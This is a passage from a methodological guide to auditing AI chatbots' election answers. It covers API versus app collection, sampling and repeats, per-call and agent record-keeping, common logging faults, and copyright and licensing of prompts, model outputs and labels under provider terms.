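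de la Fuente and colleagues had to use both routes. They reached five of their models through OpenRouter's API, with web search switched on and the location set to the relevant state. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed the prompts into its chatbot by hand. They used fresh accounts and a reset command after each prompt, but could not confirm that the command cleared everything. The study warns that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the rest. In English, Meta's Muse Spark gave accurate and complete answers to 61% of ordinary questions and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 64%, which is therefore no evidence that either is better.

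The five API results have a different weakness. According to the study, developers may put election safeguards and filters in their apps that the API lacks. A voter might therefore have seen a better or worse answer than the one the team graded, and it's impossible to tell which from the data.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but it does not publish the versions for chats with search on. An auditor could add the published prompt to her API requests to match the app more closely, but she couldn't reproduce the app with search on, which a voter looking for a registration deadline would probably want.

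Auditors have known for years that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces, and a Las Vegas Sun article about the test acknowledged this difference.

Whether to collect answers through the app or the API depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. If she wants to report what voters see, she should test the app, though the work is slow and the system prompt may be secret. The API is better for comparing models under controlled conditions, but she should then name the API in her report, not "the chatbot". If she needs the API's scale for a claim about the app, she can send a random sample of the prompts through both during the same few days. Fifty prompts would reveal a gap of 30 percentage points in the error rate but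 could easily miss a gap of 5 points. She should save the route in every record and never average the two sets of answers together.

### How many repeats

Suppose the auditor now has 400 prompts and plans to send each prompt to three models, five times per model. That makes 400 × 3 × 5 = 6,000 responses, or 2,000 per model. She wants to estimate each model's refusal rate, and could use the same 2,000 calls in other ways.

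Her estimate is uncertain for two reasons. She has only a sample of all the election questions she might have asked, and some questions are more likely than others to produce a refusal. The variance of the refusal probability from one prompt to another is the *between-prompt variance*, B. A model may also refuse the same prompt on one try and answer it on the next, and the average variance of these repeated results is the *within-prompt variance*, W. With n prompts and k repeats of each, the standard error of the refusal rate is

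SE = √((B + W/k) / n)

Repeats reduce only W, while extra prompts reduce both.

The table compares four plans for one model, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.0275. A set of 400 prompts has these values if, for example, the model always refuses 38 of them, refuses 44 half the time and never refuses the other 318. The overall refusal rate is then (38 + 22) / 400 = 15%.

| Plan | Calls | Standard error | 95% margin around 15% |
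|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, once each | 400 | 0.0179 | ±3.5 points |
| 400 prompts, five times each | 2,000 | 0.0162 | ±3.2 points |
| 2,000 different prompts, once each | 2,000 | 0.0080 | ±1.6 points |
| 1,600 different prompts, with 100 of them sent five times | 2,000 | 0.0089 | ±1.7 points |

Making five times as many calls on the old prompts hardly improves the estimate, because the model's behaviour on 356 of the 400 prompts was already certain. Making the same number of calls on new prompts instead cuts the standard error by more than half.

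This calculation assumes that the extra prompts are independent of the old ones. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 15 ordinary questions about each of ten states, but seven of the 15 were the same for every state. A model that misreads one of those seven could get it wrong for all ten states, so the 150 questions contain less information than 150 unrelated ones. Even if all 150 were independent, GPT-5.5's score of 89% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 84% would have one of about 3 points, so their order could well be chance.

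The team lists running each prompt only once as a limitation and calls the differences between models indicative. The formula suggests that adding questions would have improved the ranking more than repeating prompts. But adding a question takes a lot of work when someone has to research its reference answer, while a repeat requires only another call and another grade.

The auditor still needs repeats to interpret a later rerun. Suppose the auditor saved one answer to each of the 400 prompts, and a colleague sends all the prompts again a year later. Even if the model hasn't changed, each of the 44 uncertain prompts will give a different result about half the time, so about 22 labels will flip. The colleague can't distinguish those flips from real changes, because a single saved refusal looks the same whether the model always refused that prompt or refused it half the time.

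Saving five answers per prompt makes the distinction much easier. If the model refused a prompt five times out of five in the archive and answers it five times out of five in the rerun, chance is an unlikely explanation. An unchanged model would show a complete reversal like this, in either direction, on at least one of the 44 uncertain prompts in only about 8% of reruns. The auditor can also use the repeats to estimate W, which she needs to do the calculation above for her next audit.

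The last plan in the table is therefore a good default. It gives up little precision and leaves 100 prompts with enough answers for later comparisons. The auditor should choose those 100 at random before the collection starts. If she repeats only the prompts with surprising first answers, the audit will overstate how erratic the model is.

### The pilot and the collection

A pilot runs a few prompts through the entire process, including scoring. A pilot with 20 prompts, three models and five repeats takes 300 calls. It gives a rough estimate of the two variances and exposes faults that would otherwise spoil thousands of records.

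Some models no longer accept settings that auditors used to rely on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, can reject requests that set the temperature or a *reasoning budget*, which limits the tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. An auditor who planned to use temperature 1.0 throughout needs to know this before the collection starts, and must decide whether to omit the setting for one model or for all three. Haiku 5.5 also divides the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, so an output limit that was high enough for Haiku 4.5 may cut off Haiku 5.5's answers.

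During the pilot, a person should read the saved answers alongside their scores. In three rounds of tests that Li reviewed, an automatic answer checker marked 65 responses as wrong. Li confirmed 61 as model errors and excluded the other four because of problems with the answer's format or extraction. As with a refusal filter, an auditor should read some responses that the checker flagged and some that it didn't, because reading only the flagged ones would miss wrong answers that it accepted. If the pilot leads her to change a prompt or the scoring rule, she should leave the pilot answers out of the final results.

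A short collection period makes it less likely that a model changes halfway through. At five seconds per call, 6,000 calls in sequence take a little over eight hours. The harness should call the models and prompts in random order. If it finishes one model before starting the next, an apparent difference between models could come from how busy the service was at the time. Running one of the tests for a changed model at the start and end of the period adds few calls.

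The facts can change too. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in mid-June and warn that new laws or court decisions might change election rules afterwards. The auditor should date her reference answers so that nobody later grades a June answer against rules that took effect in October.

Model retirements also limit the time available for collection. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. An auditor who began in November and found a fault in her harness a month later would have had no model left to test. The harness should also write each record to disk as soon as it arrives. Li ran models on cheap cloud machines that the owner could reclaim at any time. He saved progress after every batch so that an interrupted run could resume.

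### The record for each call

Each call needs its own record, even if most settings stay the same. A settings file for the whole audit describes what the auditor meant to send, but the harness may have sent something else.

| Save | Reason |
|---|---|
| System prompt and full message list, exactly as sent | Others can repeat the request, and can check whether earlier messages influenced the answer |
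| Model name requested and model name returned | A mismatch can reveal that the provider redirected the request |
| Provider, endpoint and API version | The same model can answer differently at another host |
| Times sent and received, in UTC | A checker can tell whether the answer came before or after a known change |
| All settings, including reasoning effort or budget, and any left at the default | Defaults change, and a blank field could mean "default", "not accepted" or "forgotten" |
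| Whole response as it arrived | Others can rescore it or look for something the auditor didn't study |
| Stop reason | It separates a finished answer from one that hit the length limit or a filter |
| Every error and retry | A checker can see whether certain prompts failed more often |
| Harness version | If someone finds a bug, she can identify the affected answers |

Recording times in UTC, the world's reference time, avoids confusion about time zones and about the hour that repeats when clocks go back. The record below is invented but includes every item in the table. In this example, the provider was overloaded on the first attempt and returned a response on the second.

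```json
{
  "record_id": "q137-modelB-r3",
  "prompt_id": "q137",
  "repeat": 3,
  "route": "api",
  "provider": "Example Host",
  "endpoint": "/v1/generate",
  "api_version": "2026-10-01",
  "model_requested": "example-large",
  "model_returned": "example-large-2026-09-01",
  "sent_at_utc": "2026-11-12T14:03:27.418Z",
  "received_at_utc": "2026-11-12T14:03:31.902Z",
  "system_prompt": null,
  "messages": [
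    {
      "from": "user",
      "text": "Give two arguments for and two against voting by mail."
    }
  ],
  "settings": {
    "temperature": 1.0,
    "seed": "not accepted",
    "max_output_tokens": 2000,
    "reasoning_effort": "low",
    "reasoning_budget_tokens": "not accepted",
    "web_search": false
  },
  "attempts": [
    {
      "number": 1,
      "sent_at_utc": "2026-11-12T14:03:22.107Z",
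      "status": 503,
      "error": "overloaded"
    },
    {
      "number": 2,
      "sent_at_utc": "2026-11-12T14:03:27.418Z",
      "status": 200,
      "error": null
    }
  ],
  "raw_response": {
    "id": "resp_5e81c0",
    "model": "example-large-2026-09-01",
    "text": "For: it is convenient, and voters have more time to study the ballot. Against: ballots can arrive late, and officials may reject some over a signature.",
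    "stop_reason": "complete",
    "usage": {
      "input_tokens": 18,
      "reasoning_tokens": 178,
      "answer_tokens": 34
    }
  },
  "harness": {
    "name": "election-audit",
    "version": "1.2.0",
    "commit": "9f3c2ab"
  },
  "scores": [
    {
      "scorer": "refusal-rule-2",
      "label": "answer",
      "scored_at_utc": "2026-11-14T09:20:05Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

A `null` system prompt means the auditor sent none. The `commit` identifies the exact version of the harness's code. The scores form a list, so a second scorer can add a label without overwriting the first. The auditor should never edit `raw_response`, and any program that strips formatting or extracts a final answer should write to a separate field. The harness has to leave the secret key it sends with each request out of the record, or the published archive will let strangers make requests at the auditor's expense.

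A record of a call can include only what the provider returns. Haiku 5.5 responses omit the text of the model's reasoning unless the caller requests a summary, so an auditor who may want the summaries has to request them from the start.

An open-weight model's equivalent of a snapshot name is its *revision*, which identifies one exact version of the model's files. Li's early runs saved the models' names without their revisions, so someone who repeats them can't be certain of using the same files. The later runs saved both.

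### Records for agents

An agent repeatedly calls tools and acts on the results, so its final answer depends on more than the first prompt. The record should include every tool call in order, with its arguments and result, and the definitions and versions of the tools, because a provider can change a tool without changing the model. Since 7 October 2026, for example, the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's managed agent service has fetched only addresses that already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. If an agent failed to open a page after that date, the new rule may be the cause.

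When a model searches the web, the auditor should save the text of each page the model received and the time of retrieval. De la Fuente and colleagues logged whether the model had searched and which sources each answer cited, which was enough to count government and news sources. But if an election office later corrects its website, an auditor who saved only the link can't tell whether the model misread the old page or repeated an error on it.

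The *environment state* is everything the agent could read or change, such as files, installed software and database contents. The auditor can save it before and after the task, either as a copy of the disk or as the exact version of a code repository. The later copy is often the best evidence of what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

The record should also include the conversation history. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 coding sessions donated by developers, the longest of which had thousands of steps. At points in these sessions, they asked models unrelated questions, such as whether the model had a favourite programming language. One model chose Python after the real coding session but said it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length. Someone with only the archived question and answer could not explain the difference.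 Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Asking the agent a question could have changed the rest of the session. Ding and colleagues avoided this by saving the agent's context at a chosen step, asking the question in a copy and then discarding the copy. The original session continued without the question. An auditor can use the same method to ask an agent several questions at the same point in a session without one affecting the answer to the next.

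In long sessions, the software also *compacts* the conversation, replacing older parts with a shorter version to save space. This happened 169 times across 42 of the 57 sessions. The auditor should save both the full history and the compacted text, because the model received only the shorter version of the older parts from then on.

Outsiders may be unable to resume a saved session exactly. Anthropic ties Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning to the account that generated it and any linked accounts. If a different account sends that reasoning back as part of an archived conversation, the API removes it before it reaches the model, and the request still succeeds without an error. A rerun from the middle of such a session would therefore lack part of the original context, even though it would appear faithful.

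### Faults that make bad records look valid

A faulty run can still produce a full table of scores. Batzner and colleagues compared HELM's published results for the Pythia models on one reasoning test with a new run. The published answers were empty and scored zero, but in the new run the models gave real answers and scored low but above zero. A reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that the models were incapable of the task, but the saved answers showed that the fault was in how the models had been run.

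An auditor can't discard all empty answers, because some are refusals. Anthropic's API can refuse a request before the model produces any text, and may return a category such as "bio" for the reason. In an audit of refusals, deleting these responses would make the count too low. Refusals can also be missed if a model discusses the background of a question at length and runs out of tokens just before it declines to help, because a scorer that looks for a refusal will label the fragment an answer. The auditor can use the stop reason to find both the empty refusals and the truncated answers.

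Retries can also distort a refusal rate if the harness doesn't log them. Suppose a filter blocks a prompt half the time, and the harness treats a block as a technical failure and tries up to three times. All three attempts will be blocked in only one case out of eight, so the archive will show a block rate of 12.5% instead of 50%. It is reasonable to retry when a server is overloaded, but the harness should record a block as a result. If it changes the request between attempts, for instance by dropping a temperature setting that the model doesn't support, it should record that too.

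Missing timestamps become a problem when an auditor later learns of a change that may have affected the outputs. For example, Anthropic announced on 3 November 2026 that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms. An auditor who collected answers from that model throughout the autumn and wants to know whether the watermark affected them can compare earlier and later answers only if each has a timestamp, because the date on the finished file doesn't show when each answer was collected.

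Published results often omit settings as well. Batzner and colleagues examined 31 formats in which evaluators report scores. On average, 23% of a format's entries included the temperature and 27% named the platform that ran the model. Across all entries combined, 98% lacked the platform, because large sources with poor records contributed so many of them. Someone who finds two conflicting scores in such data usually can't tell whether the platform caused the difference.

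Saving only the parsed labels, such as "refusal", is the hardest mistake to repair, because nobody can apply a new scoring rule without the full responses. Li could exclude the four faulty results only because their full text had been saved.

A short program can catch most of these faults on the day of the collection. In the planned set of 6,000 responses, it should check that each combination of prompt, model and repeat appears exactly once, and that every record has a stop reason and a time within the collection period. It should also list empty and unusually short answers for a person to read, and count errors and retries for each model and prompt. If 40 records are missing, the auditor can collect them that evening and mark them as late.

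## Choosing licences for prompts, outputs, labels and code

An auditor gives other people the right to copy her records by attaching a *licence*, a public statement of what they may do with the material and on what conditions. Copyright arises automatically in most countries, so if she publishes the files without a licence, careful readers have to assume they need her permission for most copying.

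One licence rarely suits a whole archive. The auditor wrote some of the prompts and borrowed others, a company's model generated the outputs, and several people may have labelled them. For each part, she has to find out who owns any copyright, what terms she accepted from the provider, and therefore what permissions she can give others. A provider's contract can make her the owner of an output even if the output has no copyright. It can also let her publish the output but forbid her to train a competing model on it.

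### Who owns the copyright

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this by trying to register a picture with his software named as its sole author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026. The appeals court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed its reasoning. The case also did not settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for copyright to protect it.

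A January 2025 report by the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, writing a prompt does not give a person enough control over the output to make her its author. She can still claim copyright in her own text where it remains recognisable in the output, in creative changes she makes to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of outputs.

An auditor usually does none of these things, because her archive is more useful with the answers unedited and the dull ones included. Someone who picked the forty funniest limericks from the Oversight Board's audit might have copyright in that selection, but the Board's full set of 13,524 usable responses involves no such choice.

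In the European Union, copyright protects a text if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which the Court of Justice interprets as the result of free and creative choices. Lawyers generally take this to mean a person's choices, so an unedited output probably fails this test too.

The EU also has a separate *database right* for makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. It lets them stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents for 15 years, even if the contents have no copyright. It is unclear whether an audit archive qualifies. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count, and paying for a model's answers may count as creating data. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, so a Dutch university might have it but an American one would not.

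Human contributions are easier to judge. A one-line question such as "When is the registration deadline in Ohio?" is probably too short and ordinary for copyright. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 230 fictional scenarios in which a user asks for advice, and texts like those are much more likely to qualify for copyright. Their raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 and had to justify extreme scores in writing. A score alone has essentially no copyright protection, but a written justification can be protected, and the copyright may belong to the rater unless her contract transfers it. Harness code is also a human work unless a model wrote it, in which case the doubts about outputs apply to it too.

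An output can also contain somebody else's writing. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ten models that search the web with the pages they cited. When a user asked why to avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with a sentence almost identical to one on a fitness company's blog. If copyright protects that sentence, the blog's owner keeps the copyright, whatever licence the auditor puts on her dataset.

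### What each licence does

Auditors mostly choose among a few standard licences, including the Creative Commons (CC) family, ODC-BY from Open Data Commons, and MIT, a short software licence from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Licence | What a reuser must do | Good for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 1.0 | Nothing | Outputs, bare labels | The auditor gives up any legal claim to credit |
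| CC BY 4.0 | Credit the source, link to the licence, mention changes | Her own prompts, written comments, documentation | Has no force where there is no copyright or database right |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | The same, and share adapted versions under the same or a compatible licence | Borrowed questions that already carry it | She can't relabel the borrowed text as CC BY |
| ODC-BY 1.0 | Credit the database and keep its notices | A collection as a whole | Does not license the individual texts |
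| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Code | Its wording is about software and fits data badly |

CC BY is the usual choice for research data, but its conditions may not apply to pure model output. Under the licence's own terms, those conditions don't restrict any use that would be lawful without it. If an output isn't protected by copyright or a database right, a company may copy it without crediting the auditor, even if the file carries a CC BY notice.

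The notice still covers anything of the auditor's own in the file, and it reassures readers in countries where the law may differ. But CC0 is more accurate, because it waives whatever rights she may have without implying a duty she probably can't enforce. In 2023, Creative Commons encouraged the use of CC0 for AI-assisted works without much human creativity. She can still ask readers to cite the dataset, and most researchers will do so by custom.

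Including a few CC BY-SA questions in an archive usually doesn't force the whole archive under the same licence. The share-alike condition applies to adaptations, such as a translation of the questions, and placing the questions next to other material is not an adaptation. The exception concerns the European database right. If an auditor copies a substantial part of a share-alike database into her own database, and has the database right in the result, she must put her database under a compatible licence, although the individual texts in it can keep their own licences.

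ODC-BY is written as both a licence and a contract to get round the lack of copyright. The contract could in principle bind someone who copies unprotected text, but only if they accepted it, which is doubtful if they only clicked a download link.

All these choices are hard to undo. CC licences are irrevocable, so anyone who already has a copy keeps permission to use it under the original terms, even if the auditor later changes the licence notice. CC licences also don't override privacy law, so putting a CC BY notice on a stranger's medical history does not make it lawful to publish.

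A licence helps only if people can find it and it is correct. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and published the results in 2024. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and error rates exceeded 50%. Anyone who reuses questions should therefore check the licence in the original project rather than trust the label on a copy.

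### What the providers' terms allow

A contract can restrict the auditor even when nobody owns a copyright, though providers' terms are generous about ownership. Under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, an API customer owns all the output, and OpenAI transfers to the customer any rights it has, "if any". The clause stops OpenAI from claiming the text, but it doesn't create a copyright that the customer could enforce against others, because OpenAI can transfer only the rights it has.

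Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude app but not the API, make a similar transfer only if the user complies with them. An auditor who broke Anthropic's usage policy during a test might therefore not receive the rights. She would lose little if there was no copyright to transfer, but she would still have broken a contract.

For other services, the best evidence comes from researchers who checked the terms before publishing their own data. Seo and colleagues reviewed the API terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity as of 24 April 2026. They concluded that all five give the API caller ownership of responses and do not prohibit academic redistribution. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company z.ai on 15 July 2026. He found that users own the outputs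 and may publish them as research data if they disclose the use of AI and don't misrepresent it.

In its separate *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API because it believes outsiders should be able to find weaknesses and bias in its models. The policy's stricter rules for social media posts require users to review every output by hand, label it as AI-generated and avoid content that may offend others. An archive of harmful answers could hardly meet the last rule, but the research section does not repeat it. The policy's sample wording still credits GPT-3, so at least part of the policy is years old.

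OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars each party from using the other's name on its website or in its media or marketing materials without written permission. Read literally, this could require an audit project to get permission before naming OpenAI on its website as the maker of a tested model. The clause was probably meant to stop customers from advertising a partnership, and the publication policy supports that reading, but an organisation with a lawyer might check with them.

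The terms of consumer apps also limit how an auditor may collect answers. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover ChatGPT for individuals, ban automatic extraction of output. Anthropic bans access to the Claude app through bots or scripts without its explicit permission. An auditor who wants to test what ordinary users see may therefore have to type the prompts by hand, as de la Fuente and colleagues did with Meta's chatbot.

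The most common restriction on later use is a ban on building competing models, but providers word it differently. OpenAI forbids customers to use *output* to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to use the *service* to develop competing products or train models. Bronder reads z.ai's terms as restricting the use of its model-generated content for training or labelling external models. Google and xAI have also had restrictions on competing models, and an auditor should read their current wording before collecting anything.

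| Service | Terms or review | Owner of output | Collecting and publishing | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Agreement of May 2025, since replaced | Customer | Research publications welcome | No use of output for competing models, with some exceptions |
| ChatGPT, Europe | Terms for individuals | User | No automatic extraction | No use of output for competing models |
| Claude app | Terms of October 2025 | User who complies | No bots or scripts unless Anthropic permits them | No use of the service to build competing products or train models |
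| Anthropic API | Bronder, July 2026 | User | No ban on publishing research data | Check the current Commercial Terms |
| Google and xAI APIs | Seo and colleagues, April 2026 | API caller | No ban on academic redistribution | Check the current terms |
| z.ai API | Bronder, July 2026 | User | No ban on publishing research data | No use of output to train or label external models |

### Old copies of the terms

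A search can easily turn up outdated terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) let customers use output to develop models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models. Under that wording, an auditor could have trained a refusal classifier on GPT answers but not shared it. By May 2025, OpenAI had replaced the passage with the phrase "Permitted Exception", which it defines elsewhere.

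That agreement is out of date as well. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI updated it on 1 December 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The clause giving the customer ownership was still there when ConductAtlas captured the text on 19 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the main agreement if the two conflict. In them, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that their "use or distribution of Output" infringes somebody's intellectual property. One exception depends on what the customer knew or should have known, so an auditor who deliberately gets a model to recite song lyrics and then publishes them would probably not be covered.

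The auditor should record the provider's terms as she would any other test condition. On the first and last day of collection, she should save a copy of each document that applies, with its date and web address, and note whether she used the app or the API. If the provider later changes its terms, she can show what she agreed to.

Checking providers' terms can involve a lot of reading. For *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and sorted them into 15 categories, such as child safety and misinformation. Anthropic had terms in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Google's were the hardest to assemble because the Gemini API terms, the general API terms and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI all applied.

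These categories mostly cover what people may do with a model, so the comparison helps more in deciding whether an audit is allowed than whether its results can be published. All five companies ban abuse of their platforms, which often includes getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have terms on misinformation and undermining democratic processes. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will refuse to write a false notice about polling dates is sending the kind of request those terms forbid.

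Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would remove a risk for auditors, who now have to guess whether a company will treat their tests as abuse. But the evidence comes only from the documents. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers or count how often companies had enforced these terms against them, so it is unclear how much research the terms prevent.

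### Whether a training ban follows the data

A company could download the auditor's archive from a public website and train a chatbot on the answers from OpenAI's model. The auditor accepted OpenAI's ban on building competing models, but the company may not have.

The argument that the company is free to go ahead is that a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. OpenAI's ban applies to the customer, who must not break it or let her "End Users" break it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* from 2023 define an End User as someone who has an account under the customer's account or who reaches OpenAI's services through the customer's application. A stranger who downloads a file fits neither description. If the answers have no copyright, OpenAI also has no property right in them to enforce against the stranger.

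The case against the company is stronger if it has an OpenAI account, because then it has accepted the ban too. OpenAI could argue that "Output" means any answer from its services, including those requested by others. The company could reply that, under the same agreement, responses generated for other users are not its Output. But that sentence appears in a clause about ownership, and the ban mentions only "Output", so both sides have an argument. z.ai's restriction seems easier to apply to downloaded text than Anthropic's, because z.ai's concerns the content, while Anthropic's concerns use of its service, which a person who only reads a file is not using.

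A provider might also take action against the auditor. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid her to "help another person" use the service in a prohibited way. Anthropic could accuse her of this if she collected millions of answers and advertised them as training material for a rival chatbot. The accusation would be far-fetched if she published 2,000 answers about elections so that others could check her refusal counts, but a provider can close her account without winning a lawsuit.

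The ban probably does not bind a downloader who has no account. It is unclear whether it binds account holders, so a cautious company that has an account would get legal advice before training on the data.

An auditor who uses CC BY can describe the provider's terms in a separate notice, so that account holders know about a promise they may have made and don't mistake it for part of the licence. She shouldn't add "no training of competing models" to CC BY as a further condition, because the result would no longer be CC BY, and readers and programs that recognise the standard name would misunderstand the terms.

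### How published audits have handled it

Some releases are simple to license because the researchers wrote all the prompts. Ariel and Laban released their scenarios, 4,134 scored responses and scoring guide under CC BY 4.0 and their code under MIT. They queried models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through APIs, and ran models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and NVIDIA on their own hardware. Their documentation advises against training on the data without filtering it, but this is a recommendation about quality, not a licence condition. Users can understand these terms quickly, but the CC BY notice that validly covers the scenarios also covers the outputs, where it may have no legal force.

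Running an open-weight model locally avoids the API contract, but the model has its own licence. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, banned using outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

Seo and colleagues could not use one licence for everything because they took their questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The 11,200 question titles remain under Stack Exchange's CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, the 112,000 model responses and the research labels are under CC BY 4.0, and the code is under MIT. The release leaves out the text of the 231,105 web pages the team downloaded to check citations, because nobody could review the terms of so many sites. For these pages, it includes only the addresses and the sentences in which models cited them.

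That decision limits what others can check. Anyone can recompute the published failure rates from the labels, but to judge whether a label is right, readers need the page the model cited. They have to download it again, and it may have changed or disappeared. One answer in the study cited a US government climate site that had already shut down in June 2025. For a small audit, the auditor could ask the owners of the most important pages for permission, or publish short quotations where the law allows them.

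Seo and colleagues also tell reusers to name the provider and model and to comply with each provider's terms at the time of reuse. This is a sensible warning, but CC BY itself does not require reusers to obey a provider's terms, so a reader who sees only the licence label will not learn of the instruction.

Bronder handled a similar conflict more explicitly. In his experiment, z.ai's GLM-5.2 played a text adventure while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 narrated it. He published the game logs under CC BY 4.0, which permits any use, including training. z.ai's terms restrict training and labelling, so he marked the files derived from its model as AI-generated and added a notice about the upstream terms. He could not put each company's text in a separate file because the models take turns in every game, and a log missing half the turns would be useless. He describes his review as a reading of the terms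 on one date, not legal advice.

The coding-session study by Ding and colleagues involved even more contracts, because they reached their main set of 23 models through eight API services, some of which host other companies' models. They chose CC BY-SA 4.0 for the data they own and Apache-2.0 for the code. Apache-2.0 is permissive like MIT but also includes an explicit patent licence. For the model outputs, they promised to review each provider's terms in the final version of the paper. Where a provider does not permit redistribution, they plan to publish scripts and the original sessions so that readers can generate the outputs.

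With scripts alone, others can only rerun the audit, which needs a working endpoint. Ding and colleagues had to switch hosts when Together AI closed its DeepSeek V3 endpoint before they had finished a follow-up check. If a provider forbids publishing outputs, the auditor can at least publish her labels and a checksum of each withheld output. Someone who later gets access to the originals can use the checksums to confirm that they are the same texts.

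The donated sessions also contained material that developers had copied from elsewhere, such as software documentation. Ding and colleagues kept it only if the donor confirmed that the source had an open licence, and otherwise replaced it with a marker. Auditors who accept conversations from volunteers need a similar rule, since volunteers can give permission only for what they wrote themselves.

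LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between real users and 25 language models, is released under a restrictive agreement instead of an open licence. Recipients may not pass the dataset on to third parties or try to identify the users. They must follow the terms of each model whose outputs they use, and they must delete their copies if the publisher asks. Because recipients have to accept these conditions before downloading the data, the conditions bind them as a contract even where the text has no copyright.

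This makes the data harder to build on. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models express values, used 26,334 opening questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another collection, ShareGPT. A researcher who wants to share such a selection can publish the conversation identifiers and the code that picked them, but not the LMSYS questions. Someone who finds wrong labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M can publish a list of corrections but not a corrected copy. If the publisher withdraws the original, researchers can no longer use the identifiers to retrieve the conversations.

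### A licence table for the election audit

Suppose the auditor took 150 of her 400 election questions from a question-and-answer site that uses CC BY-SA 4.0 and wrote the other 250 herself. She used three models through the OpenAI, Anthropic and z.ai APIs. Two colleagues labelled the outputs and wrote short comments on the difficult ones.

Her records contain the full text of every message she sent, so putting questions and outputs in separate files would not keep their licences apart. With three models and five repeats, the 150 borrowed questions appear in 150 × 3 × 5 = 2,250 of the 6,000 records. Removing them would make the records harder to check. She can instead leave them in and state that the message field of those records is under CC BY-SA, while the other fields have their own licences. Some outputs will also repeat a borrowed question before answering it, and the repeated words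 stay under CC BY-SA.

She still has to decide how to license the outputs. CC BY would be defensible, and several of the releases above use it. She chooses CC0 because she did not write the answers and doubts that she could enforce a demand for credit. CC0 waives only her own rights, so it makes no promise on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, z.ai or the owner of any text that a model copied. She puts a notice like this one next to the z.ai outputs:

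```text
These texts are AI-generated. I collected them through the z.ai API on
12 November 2026 and have not edited them.

I waive any copyright or database right I hold in them under CC0 1.0.
I cannot waive other people's rights.

z.ai's terms, as I read them on 12 November 2026, restrict the use of its
model-generated content to train or label other models. If you have agreed
to those terms, check whether they apply to your use. The file terms.md
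lists the documents I read, with their dates and addresses.
```

The notices for OpenAI and Anthropic have the same form, with the restriction changed to match each company's own. Before publishing, she gets written permission from her two colleagues to release their comments. She also checks that the questions she borrowed carry the licence shown on the site, and saves a link to each question to credit its writer.

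| Part of the archive | Licence and notice | Reason | What a reuser should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 borrowed questions | CC BY-SA 4.0, with a link and credit for each | The writers chose this licence, and she can't change it | Credit the writers and share adapted questions under the same or a compatible licence |
| 250 questions of her own | CC BY 4.0 | She wrote them, and the longer ones probably have copyright | Credit her and mention changes |
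| 2,000 OpenAI outputs | CC0 1.0 for her rights, with a notice about OpenAI's terms | She may publish them but agreed not to build competing models with them | Check OpenAI's terms before training a model, especially as an account holder |
| 2,000 Anthropic outputs | CC0 1.0 for her rights, with a notice about the Commercial Terms | The API terms apply, not those of the Claude app | Check Anthropic's terms before training a model |
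| 2,000 z.ai outputs | CC0 1.0 for her rights, with the notice above | z.ai restricts training and labelling, which CC0 does not mention | Check z.ai's terms before training a model or using the outputs as labels |
| 6,000 labels | CC0 1.0 | A bare "refusal" or "answer" has little or no copyright | Cite the dataset as a courtesy |
| Written comments on difficult outputs | CC BY 4.0, with her colleagues' permission | Her colleagues wrote them | Credit the people named in the file |
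| Harness and scoring code | MIT | It is a standard licence for software | Keep the copyright and licence notice |

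## Deciding what to withhold

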